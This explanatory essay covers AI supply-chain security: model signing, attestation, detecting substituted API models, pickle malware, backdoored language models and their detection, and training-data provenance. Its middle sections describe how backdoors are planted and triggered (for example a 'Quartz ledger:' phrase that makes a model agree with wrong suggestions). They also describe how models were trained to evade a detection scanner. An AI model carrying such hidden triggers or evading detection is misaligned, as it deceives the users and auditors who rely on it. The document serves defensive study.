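The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing models in June 2025. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, the developer's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including weights, settings and vocabulary, and lists the files and their hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate signature file, which the developer publishes beside the model. Before loading the model, the recipient's software checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hashes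 and compares them with those in the manifest.

Suppose the hospital's model has three files and someone changed one byte of the weights in transit. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 7c1e…a4 | 19f0…d3 |
| config.json | 52bb…08 | 52bb…08 |
| tokenizer.json | e6d9…71 | e6d9…71 |

The first row doesn't match, so verification fails and the software should refuse to load any of the files. As with a C2PA manifest, writing the new hash into the list would invalidate the developer's signature. The attacker could sign the new list with another key, but the hospital would notice if it checked who signed it.

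In Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the writer signed a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2, deleted its configuration file and ran the check again. It failed with the message "Signature mismatch". Red Hat also explains that the format has one signature for the whole list because, if a developer signed each file separately, somebody could combine genuine files from different releases and every signature would still pass.

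### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

A developer can sign with an ordinary secret key and keep using it for years. This is simple, but if a thief copies the key, the developer has to replace it and tell every user. Users also need a reliable way to get the right public key. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, complains that newer signing tools have given up on solving that problem.

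Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a *transparency log*, a public list that anyone can add to but nobody can remove entries from unnoticed. The log entry also serves as a timestamp, so the signature remains valid after the certificate expires.

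The log also lets a company watch for signatures made in its name. If a rogue employee signs an unapproved model as the company, the signature appears in the public log, where the company can see it and raise the alarm. The log does not prevent the signature, and it helps only if somebody monitors it. Sigstore runs the log centrally, but Josefsson does not consider this a major problem because outside monitors and witnesses check the log.

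Users no longer need to find a public key, but they need to know which identity to expect. IBM tells users of its Granite models to check for the address granite.preview@ibm.com. An attacker could get a valid Sigstore certificate for a similar-looking address.

### Signing the process as well as the file

Like a photograph's credential, a valid signature shows the hospital only who signed these exact bytes. It does not show how the developer trained the model, whether the model is safe, or whether an intruder was using the developer's account. When Google argues for signing, it assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

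A *build attestation* is meant to cover some of this. It is a signed statement from the service that produced a file, recording the source, steps and settings it used. Software developers already use these statements widely, but an attack in May 2026 showed how they can fail. According to SLSA (2026), the project behind a leading standard for build attestations, attackers published 84 malicious files under the names of 42 packages from TanStack, a maker of JavaScript tools. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

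The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a badly configured automatic check ran their program with the project's own permissions. The program planted altered files in a cache, a store of components that TanStack's release process later reused. When the release process loaded them, the attackers' code copied a login token from the computer's memory. With the token, they obtained a genuine Sigstore certificate and published the packages without forging anything. The resulting attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release process and the expected build service, and nobody could have told them apart from those on legitimate releases.

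Several news reports said that the packages had met Level 3 of the SLSA standard. The SLSA project replies that attestations from npm, the registry where the packages appeared, reach only Level 2. Level 3 requires a build service to stop one build from planting files in another's cache and to keep signing credentials out of reach. Either measure would have blocked this attack. The project is defending its own standard, but the rule about caches is explicit. It also acknowledges that Level 3 cannot show that the source code was harmless.

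Evidence from outside the attestations could have exposed the attack. Both release runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed runs would have flagged the malicious ones within minutes. Independent *rebuilders*, who build the same source on their own machines, would not have used the poisoned cache. If the build gives identical results every time, their clean copy would have differed from the published one.

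For AI models, this kind of record is still mostly a plan. Sigstore calls trusted provenance for machine-learning workflows a future step. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes linking signed statements about the training data, the weights, any compressed copies, the running service and each answer. Each statement would contain a hash of the one before, so an auditor could trace an answer back to the data. The proposal is one person's draft, not an adopted standard, and Sharif notes that no production system signs each answer this way. Rebuilding a model to check it is also much harder than rebuilding a program, because few organisations could afford to repeat a large training run.

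### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and describes itself as the first major hub to offer signed models. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Kaggle, which Google owns, worked with OpenSSF on a prototype that signs models automatically when their makers upload them. A signature made at upload cannot reveal tampering that happened earlier.

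A signature protects only people who check it. OpenSSF recommends checking when a model reaches a hub, when someone chooses it for an application, and when someone uses it to make another model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), industry guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, includes maturity levels for adopting the practice. But IBM's users have to install a separate program and run the check themselves. A hub could run the check for everyone and display the result, as Sigstore proposes, although users would then have to trust the hub.

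### Fine-tuned, merged and quantized copies

Many people run a modified copy of a model, and any change to the weights invalidates the original signature. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and merging combines the weights of several models into new ones. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, often about four instead of 16, so a model can run on a laptop. The person who makes the copy can sign it, but that signature does not show that the copy came from the signed original. Somebody could add a backdoor while quantizing a model and then sign the result.

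Quantizing a model takes little enough compute that a checker could, in principle, quantize the original weights again and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined how often published information makes this possible for 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular file format for quantized models. For 148 of them, a checker could in principle get both the full-precision weights and any calibration data. None recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization, partly because the format has no place to record how the quantizing program was compiled and only 19 repositories named the program's version on their information page.

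These details matter because processors differ in how they round. To calculate a × b + c, some round once at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The results occasionally differ in the last digit. Quantization divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the best scale for each block, so a tiny difference can lead to another scale and change the stored bytes. Two honest people can therefore quantize the same model and get files with different hashes.

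Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. They matched one using only the details on the information pages. They matched seven on an ordinary PC processor when they also supplied the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model and used a build that rounds after each operation. The eighth came from an older version of the program, and they never found the right settings.

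They also needed the publisher's *importance matrix*, a file of statistics that shows which weights matter most. When they recalculated one from the same text, the result differed slightly and changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (blocks of data). The publisher therefore has to release the exact file and include its hash in a signed record.

One compiler setting fixed the rounding problem for four kinds of quantized file, which came out identical on both types of processor tested. The effect on quality was negligible, with a standard measure of error rising from 10.744 to 10.750. But in September 2026 the setting was still not the default in llama.cpp, the main program for making these files.

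Liu and Tsai found that accepting small differences, instead of requiring an exact match, would leave room for an attacker to make about two million small changes to a model with 1.5 billion weights. By slightly altering the numbers for only a single word, they made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistical checks detected the change. They therefore recommend exact matching. The person who quantizes a model would sign a list of all the inputs, and independent rebuilders would publish their results in a transparency log. Even this would not catch an original model designed to misbehave only after quantization, because an honest rebuild would reproduce the fault.

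### Hosted models

Many customers never receive any weights. They send text to a company's API and get text back, so they have no weights to hash. The company could save money by running a smaller or more heavily quantized model than the one it advertises.

A user can test whether an API is serving the expected model unchanged by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that collects answers to the same prompts from both sources and counts how often they have the same token in the same position. If answers from the two sources match each other less often than answers from a single source do, the models or their settings probably differ. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected changes such as quantization and watermarking with a median success rate of 77.4%.

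In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. If the false-positive rate was 5%, as in their simulations, the test would flag only one or two honest endpoints by chance. A difference does not prove fraud, however, because a company may have quantized the model or handled a setting incorrectly without meaning to deceive.

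Resellers appear to be less reliable. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claim to provide access to leading models and were used in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services by *fingerprinting*, or sending chosen questions and finding which known model gives the most similar answers. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two services' versions of GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

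On endpoints whose models the researchers knew, fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm. Some of the 11 may still be errors, since two matched a more expensive model than the one advertised, which a cheating reseller would have little reason to supply. A correct match also doesn't prove that the service is good. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint but answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% for Google's own API.

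The problem may extend to businesses that offer many companies' models through one interface. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) audited ten such businesses and also reported silent substitutions, along with incorrect bills and lost parts of conversations.

### Detecting occasional substitution

A company that substitutes a cheaper model for only one request in ten is harder to catch. Honest companies also choose different settings for randomness, repetition and default instructions, and a test has to allow for these. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, score each answer by how improbable its words are according to the advertised model, a quantity called *surprisal*:

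z = (surprisal of the answer − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

The software first adjusts the assumed randomness setting until the scores for the whole batch balance around zero. This removes most of the effect of legitimate settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. Individual answers from another model still stand out, so the software counts how many answers score above 3. For one model under ordinary use, an endpoint failed if more than five of its 200 answers scored that high.

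The researchers tried this on 26 endpoints that they judged to be honest from published details and a short test. No endpoint had a false-positive rate above 6.9%. They then mixed in answers from other models to simulate cheating. With a tenth of the answers replaced, the method detected the substitution from 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computing. The researchers also adjusted versions of two earlier tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, to tolerate the same honest settings. These versions detected none of the occasional substitution.

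The method has serious limitations. In one setting, where the substitute was the advertised model's own predecessor, it succeeded at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. An endpoint that openly added its own instructions to every request failed in most audits. The tester also needs the advertised model's weights, so a customer cannot use it on Claude or GPT-6.

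A dishonest company can also try to recognise a test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that it could send familiar benchmark questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. They also found that text classifiers distinguished a quantized model's answers from the original's with close to 50% accuracy, about as good as guessing.

### Hardware attestation

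Hardware can provide evidence that does not depend on the model's answers. Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that the machine's owner cannot secretly alter. The chip computes a hash of the software and weights loaded there and signs it. With this signed record, called an *attestation*, a customer can compare the hash with a published one, much as they could if they had the files. Since the hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, this could also work for secret models.

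Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one NVIDIA H100 chip running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. With 64 requests at once, total output fell by less than 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by about 15%. Companies usually serve many customers at once, so the smaller slowdown is probably more relevant to them, although the slowdown might differ for a model spread over many chips.

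Attestation is much stronger evidence than a statistical test, but a customer can't obtain it unless the company cooperates. The company needs suitable chips, and customers must be able to inspect the software that runs the model. The customer's encrypted connection must also end inside the protected area, or the company could attest one machine and answer from another. Customers still have to trust the chip maker. If the company runs a quantized copy, the measurement will match that copy and not the developer's signed weights, so the customer will also need a record of how the copy was made.

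## Testing a model for what a signature cannot show

Once the hospital has verified the signature on its record-summarising model, it knows who released the files but not whether they are safe to use. Three content checks can help: scanning the files for executable code, testing how the model behaves, and examining its weights and internal activity for signs of a backdoor.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model file, which can run when someone loads the model, from a backdoor in the model's weights. A malware scanner won't find the backdoor because the weights contain no program for it to detect.

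### Code hidden in model files

A file of weights needs to hold only numbers, but loading one can run a program. The usual cause is *pickle*, a Python format that can save almost any kind of object. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. An attacker can add an instruction that downloads malware and runs it before anyone uses the model. *Beyond F1* (2026) notes that Python's documentation warns about this danger. The machine-learning library PyTorch offers a restricted loading mode to reduce it.

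A model file in the *safetensors* format contains no executable instructions. It has a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves, so loading it only copies numbers into memory. The format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, or against harmful code in separate Python scripts that a developer supplies with the model.

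Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (2026) reports that 929 of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 contained pickle models. People who download these models depend on scanners, which look for dangerous instructions without running them.

The researchers behind the survey also built a scanner and tested it on 92 malicious models and 959 harmless ones. It caught all 92 malicious models, but with so few tests the true miss rate could still be about 3%, and a new kind of attack might evade the scanner more often than those tested. The researchers had themselves found a new kind of attack that existing scanners missed. Pickle lets a short code stand for a function, and an attacker can make that code point to a dangerous function.

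*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports much worse results for scanners on Hugging Face, which were tested with malicious files in several formats. Picklescan detected none of the main test files and classified even a malicious pickle as "not a pickle". ClamAV, a general antivirus program, also flagged none of them. Protect AI's scanner caught an ordinary malicious pickle but missed two attacks in another format, skops. JFrog's scanner recognised malicious code in some models but explained one of its warnings incorrectly.

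Hugging Face displays the most severe verdict from its scanners, so a user gets a warning if any scanner catches an attack. The hospital would still be safer refusing pickle files than scanning them, because the scanners might miss an attack.

### What 3,000 successful tests leave open

Suppose the hospital next has the model summarise 3,000 randomly chosen patient records, and doctors find no serious errors. As with random tests of a program, the hospital can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If it summarises 200,000 records a year, that limit still allows up to 200 serious errors a year. In general, the upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n, so showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

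The calculation applies only to records like the ones tested. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example of what it can miss. A small model answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" and normally ignores a wrong suggestion from the user. When the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", a backdoor makes the model agree with the suggestion.

That phrase is four tokens long, and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 5.8 billion billion possible four-token sequences. Random testing is therefore as hopeless here as it was for Thompson's secret password. The tester would also have to include a wrong suggestion in each question, because the backdoor has no visible effect without one.

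Triggers are often easier to set off than this suggests. Microsoft found that part of a trigger can activate a backdoor, and that in some models a single token is enough. A tester could try all 49,152 tokens one by one, but this would miss a trigger that was a writing style or a topic.

A low failure rate is also poor protection against someone who can choose the input. If a trigger phrase appears by chance in one patient record in ten million, the hospital will probably never see it in testing. But an attacker who can put the phrase in a referral letter can activate the backdoor every time.

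### A backdoor that no efficient inspection can find

Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so the remaining option is to look inside the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that for some models this cannot work either. They consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

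Their stronger theorem covers an inspector who has the weights, the design of the model and all the training data. For every efficient test,

share of backdoored models flagged − share of clean models flagged ≈ 0

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The difference is so small that a flag from any such test would provide almost no evidence.

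This result applies to two kinds of model, each with a single hidden layer of random features. For one kind, it assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some encryption systems meant to resist quantum computers rely on similar assumptions. For the other kind, it assumes the same about a problem of finding a hidden pattern in random data.

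A second theorem applies to any classifier but assumes a weaker inspector, who can only send inputs and read the answers. If unforgeable digital signatures exist, a trainer can plant a backdoor such that no efficient inspector will find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it may have a backdoor. One defence they discuss is a form of provenance check in which the trainer proves that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data, with random numbers it did not choose. This could work if the customer only needs computing power, but it is much harder if the customer also relies on the trainer to design the model.

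### Whether the theorem applies to language models

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 theorem for inspectors with full access covers only single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution. Modern language models have many layers and weights learned through long training, so the theorem does not prove that somebody could hide such a backdoor in the hospital's model.

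Even within its scope, the 2022 backdoor based on lattice problems may be less useful than it sounds. Many models already make mistakes when someone changes an input slightly in the right way. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker without the key to this backdoor can do better than the person who has it.

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the impossibility result to a class of deep networks. Their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as almost identical. If the first layer compresses n input values to m, the total variation distance between backdoored and clean models is roughly √(m/n), ignoring slowly growing factors. As with detectors of AI text, this distance limits how well any test can tell the two apart, even one with unlimited computing power.

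The result requires the first layer to consist of fixed random numbers and the later layers to keep different inputs reasonably far apart. Ordinary language models do not meet these conditions. Another line of work covers language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider its method far from practical.

Whether a defender can recognise a backdoor's trigger also depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, as in many attacks with poisoned data. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. If the rule behind the trigger is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn from examples, the model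 cannot learn it either.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. Both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when the rule was as hard as a cryptographic problem.

This is a good reply for poisoned data but only a partial one for the hospital. A defender rarely has labelled triggers, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not provide them. The argument also does not cover a developer who sets the weights directly, which the hospital has to consider if it distrusts the developer.

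### What scanners have found

In practice, researchers have detected many of the backdoors they planted. The largest effort was TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main detection methods that came out of it. One is to check the weights for statistical oddities, which is fast but works poorly on large models. The other is to search for the trigger or the response it produces.

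The most successful scanner for language models, BAIT, searches for the response that a backdoor is meant to produce. If a backdoor makes a model write a fixed sentence, supplying the first word of that sentence often makes each following word unusually likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and looks for a sequence that the model continues with unusually high probability. In a test on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, it had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from other uses. In the programme's own test round, its AUC was 1.

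Four teams' detectors achieved that perfect score. The evaluators then tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and in the worst case a detector did about as well as guessing. This is a serious weakness, because an unreliable trigger may be enough for an attacker who can try it many times.

Microsoft's scanner looks for a backdoor's trigger. Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then tests suspicious phrases from those fragments. A trigger usually draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much less varied.

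The scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models had up to 14 billion parameters. The false-positive rate is much less certain than the detection rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13.

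A test that uses text the model produces without a prompt depends on the model revealing its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test with a backdoor that responded to obsessive writing about a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

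Khilar's method subtracts the weights of the trusted original from those of the fine-tuned copy, then scores each token by how strongly the changes affect it, all without running the suspect model. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean copies. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the highest-ranking token was "ledger".

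The method ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When adjusted for how much fine-tuning had changed each model overall, it flagged none of six clean models. But when Khilar trained eight backdoored models to keep this measurement low, the method failed on all of them, and their backdoors still worked every time. The method also needs a trusted original, which the hospital would not have if it distrusted the base model's developer.

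Most published figures come from backdoors that researchers planted with known methods. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues changed how they planted backdoors and questioned whether high benchmark accuracy carries over to real attacks. TrojAI was also limited to language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the largest models are many times bigger.

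A flagged behaviour may also be real without anyone having planted it. Reese and colleagues found that clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker may be able to exploit these like planted triggers. Such a weakness would matter to the hospital, but would not be evidence that the developer had acted maliciously.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

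A defender may be able to stop a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Their simplest example is an untrusted program for adding and subtracting numbers modulo n, where results wrap round like the hours on a clock. The program is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program work out x + u and y − u, then add the two results. The u cancels out, so the user gets x + y without asking for it directly.

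All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this 101 times with different random numbers and takes the most common answer, that answer will be wrong less than about 1% of the time, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same idea can protect some machine-learning models, including against backdoors that nobody can detect. It works when the correct answers are close to a simple mathematical relationship, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Goldwasser and colleagues' defence does not need access to the weights or assume that the model is trustworthy. But the hospital cannot use it, because there is no known way to split a patient's history into random pieces and add the summaries back together.

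More general attempts to clean models have been less reliable. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in an experiment by Anthropic. TrojAI's researchers reduced the effect of some backdoors, but Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. *LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests that this is partly because internal features that identify a trigger almost perfectly do not necessarily control the response to it, so switching them off may leave the backdoor working.

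### Chinese open-weight models

When tests cannot rule out a hidden backdoor, it is natural to consider who made the model. On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs recommend barring these models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also recommend systematic evaluations and an AI bill of materials, which lists the components in an AI product.

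The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese AI models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American phone networks before Congress paid $5 billion to replace it. The committee warns that an American company may depend on a model whose developer answers to the Chinese government, and that anyone can adapt and rename the model without disclosing its origin. It also warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in the models' behaviour and security. The think tank CNAS (2026) similarly argues that widespread use of the models gives China leverage even if its government does nothing.

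The report's foreword cites test results on a different danger, the use of AI models for cyberattacks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. An American AI developer found that the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the report, someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

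These findings are good evidence that criminals could misuse the model. They do not show that Zhipu planted a backdoor, or that the model would harm a company using it for customer service. Keeping American contractors from using it would not stop criminals, who can download the same weights.

Where a model runs also affects the risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report says that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US-based infrastructure. Customers' messages need not go to Alibaba, and Alibaba cannot change the copy Airbnb has already downloaded. But the original weights could still contain a backdoor.

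### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has also judged an American developer by its identity. In February and March 2026, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic had refused to drop its concerns about using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

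Courts have disagreed about the decision. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the official record supporting the government's actions as "slim". On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in mid-November.

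The majority's main concern was what Anthropic might do later. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might alter Claude to stop it from performing national-security tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Testing the current version of Claude could not settle whether Anthropic would do this, because the next version might behave differently.

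Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the designation for a similar reason, arguing that the military faces uncertainty when an important supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the appeals ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors unsure what could count as one.

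Some of the judges' other concerns would apply to almost any supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the appeals hearing, Katsas called the model unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Nobody can fully predict or explain competing large language models either, so these concerns support testing and monitoring every model but are weak reasons to exclude one company.

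A company that downloads Chinese weights has to worry about what the developer did before release, but it can keep its copy unchanged. A customer who receives Claude through a service also has to worry about later changes. A contract that required advance notice of changes, or let the customer stay on a fixed version with a signed hash, would reduce that risk without excluding the supplier.

### When to judge a model by its supplier

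A supplier's identity matters most when the supplier could design a backdoor to pass the available tests. Suppose a buyer puts the chance of a backdoor at 1% for a model from a developer it distrusts and 0.1% for one from a developer it trusts. Microsoft's scanner missed five of 41 planted backdoors and raised no false alarms, so a clean result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 5/41, or 0.12. The chance for the distrusted model falls from 1% to about 0.12%, close to the 0.1% for the trusted model before any scan.

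If the developer knew about the scanner and trained the model to evade it, the chance stays at 1%. Khilar's experiments show that a small change in training can defeat a particular scanner. A well-funded developer, or a government with power over one, could make such a change, so a scan result is weaker evidence when the buyer has reason to suspect either. This is the best argument for excluding some suppliers from systems where a single failure could be disastrous.

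The argument is weaker for everyday uses. A model that drafts replies for a person to check can do only limited damage, and rejecting it because of its country of origin means giving up a cheap, useful tool to avoid a risk nobody has measured. Trusted suppliers can also have dishonest employees or compromised systems, as TanStack's genuine but malicious releases showed. Buyers who skip testing because they trust the developer would miss these problems, as well as ordinary mistakes and accidental shortcuts.

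A rule about origin is also hard to enforce once people have fine-tuned, merged and renamed a model. An AI bill of materials would help if suppliers filled it in honestly. But a supplier could leave out the Chinese model it started from, and the buyer would then need to compare the product's weights or answers with those of known models.

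## Auditing where training data came from

An attacker can give a model a backdoor by planting documents in its training data. So a hospital that has scanned its record-summarising model and found no backdoor still has reason to ask what data the model was trained on. Other people ask for different reasons. An illustrator, for example, may suspect that a company trained a model on her drawings.

*Data lineage* is the record of where training data came from and what people did to it afterwards. An auditor first lists every source, with the date of collection and a hash of each file. The auditor then checks whether the developer had permission to use the data, which depends on each source's licence and, for personal data, on consent. Next, the auditor records how the developer changed the data, including which filters removed documents and which model wrote any *synthetic* (machine-generated)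 text. Finally, the auditor tests whether these records are true.

Suppose the hospital's model was trained partly on a set of medical questions whose download page lists a licence that allows any use. The auditor finds that a volunteer assembled the set from two older ones. A university had released one of them for research only, and an AI model had written the other. The licence on the download page is therefore wrong, and the auditor could not have learned this by reading the questions.

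### Licences that are missing or wrong

Mistakes like this are common. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections. For each dataset, they gathered every licence mentioned in its research paper and on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself, because many licences on such pages cover only the code.

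With help from legal experts, the team sorted the licences by whether they allow commercial use, require users to credit the source, and require anything made from the data to carry the same licence. If a dataset had several licences, the strictest condition counted. The team also traced the text to its original source, such as Wikipedia, Reddit or another AI model.

Over 72% of the popular datasets had no stated licence on GitHub and Hugging Face. The team reduced that share to 30% by searching further, so the information often existed but had not been passed on with the data. Hugging Face showed the wrong category of permitted use for 66% of the licences the team analysed there, and the category shown was often more permissive than the creator had intended.

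These figures date from 2023 and cover fine-tuning data, not the much larger web collections that developers use for initial training. The audit also relied on what creators claimed. A creator who copies other people's text may have no right to license it, and Mahari and colleagues note that whether they do has to be settled case by case.

### Bought books and pirated books

Two copies of a book can have the same words but a different legal status. The *Order on Fair Use* in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by three authors in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic built a library of books. The company downloaded millions of them from pirate sites. It also bought printed books, tore off the bindings and scanned the pages. It acquired some books both ways.

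According to *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, Judge William Alsup ruled on June 23, 2025, that training language models on the books was fair use, which US copyright law permits without the owner's consent. He also ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use, because each digital copy replaced a printed one that Anthropic had discarded, but that keeping pirated copies in the library was infringement. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims.

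Receipts, scanning records and download logs could have shown which copies were lawful, but examining the text or a model trained on it could not. The dates in those records matter because Alsup wrote that buying a book later would not excuse having pirated it earlier, though it might affect the damages. This was one trial judge's decision, and other judges need not follow it. It concerned how Anthropic obtained and kept its copies, so it gives no reason to think that a model trained on pirated books works differently from one trained on purchased books.

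### What the EU requires

Outsiders rarely see records of where training data came from. Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the official template, which has three sections. The first covers the developer, the model and the broad types of data. The second covers the sources, including public and private datasets, pages crawled from the web, users' data and synthetic data. The third covers how the developer dealt with limits on text and data mining and how it removed illegal content.

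The duty also applies to open-source models. Developers of models already on the market when it took effect have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If they cannot recover some of the information, they should say what is missing and why.

Few developers complied at first. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively but had found only five summaries by January 12, 2026. On August 2, the EU gained the power to enforce the rule (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is the same as under its marking rules. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

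The prospect of fines seems to have produced more summaries, but not very informative ones. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports a search by researchers in Dublin in early August. They found 39 summaries and graded 38 of them, mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary.

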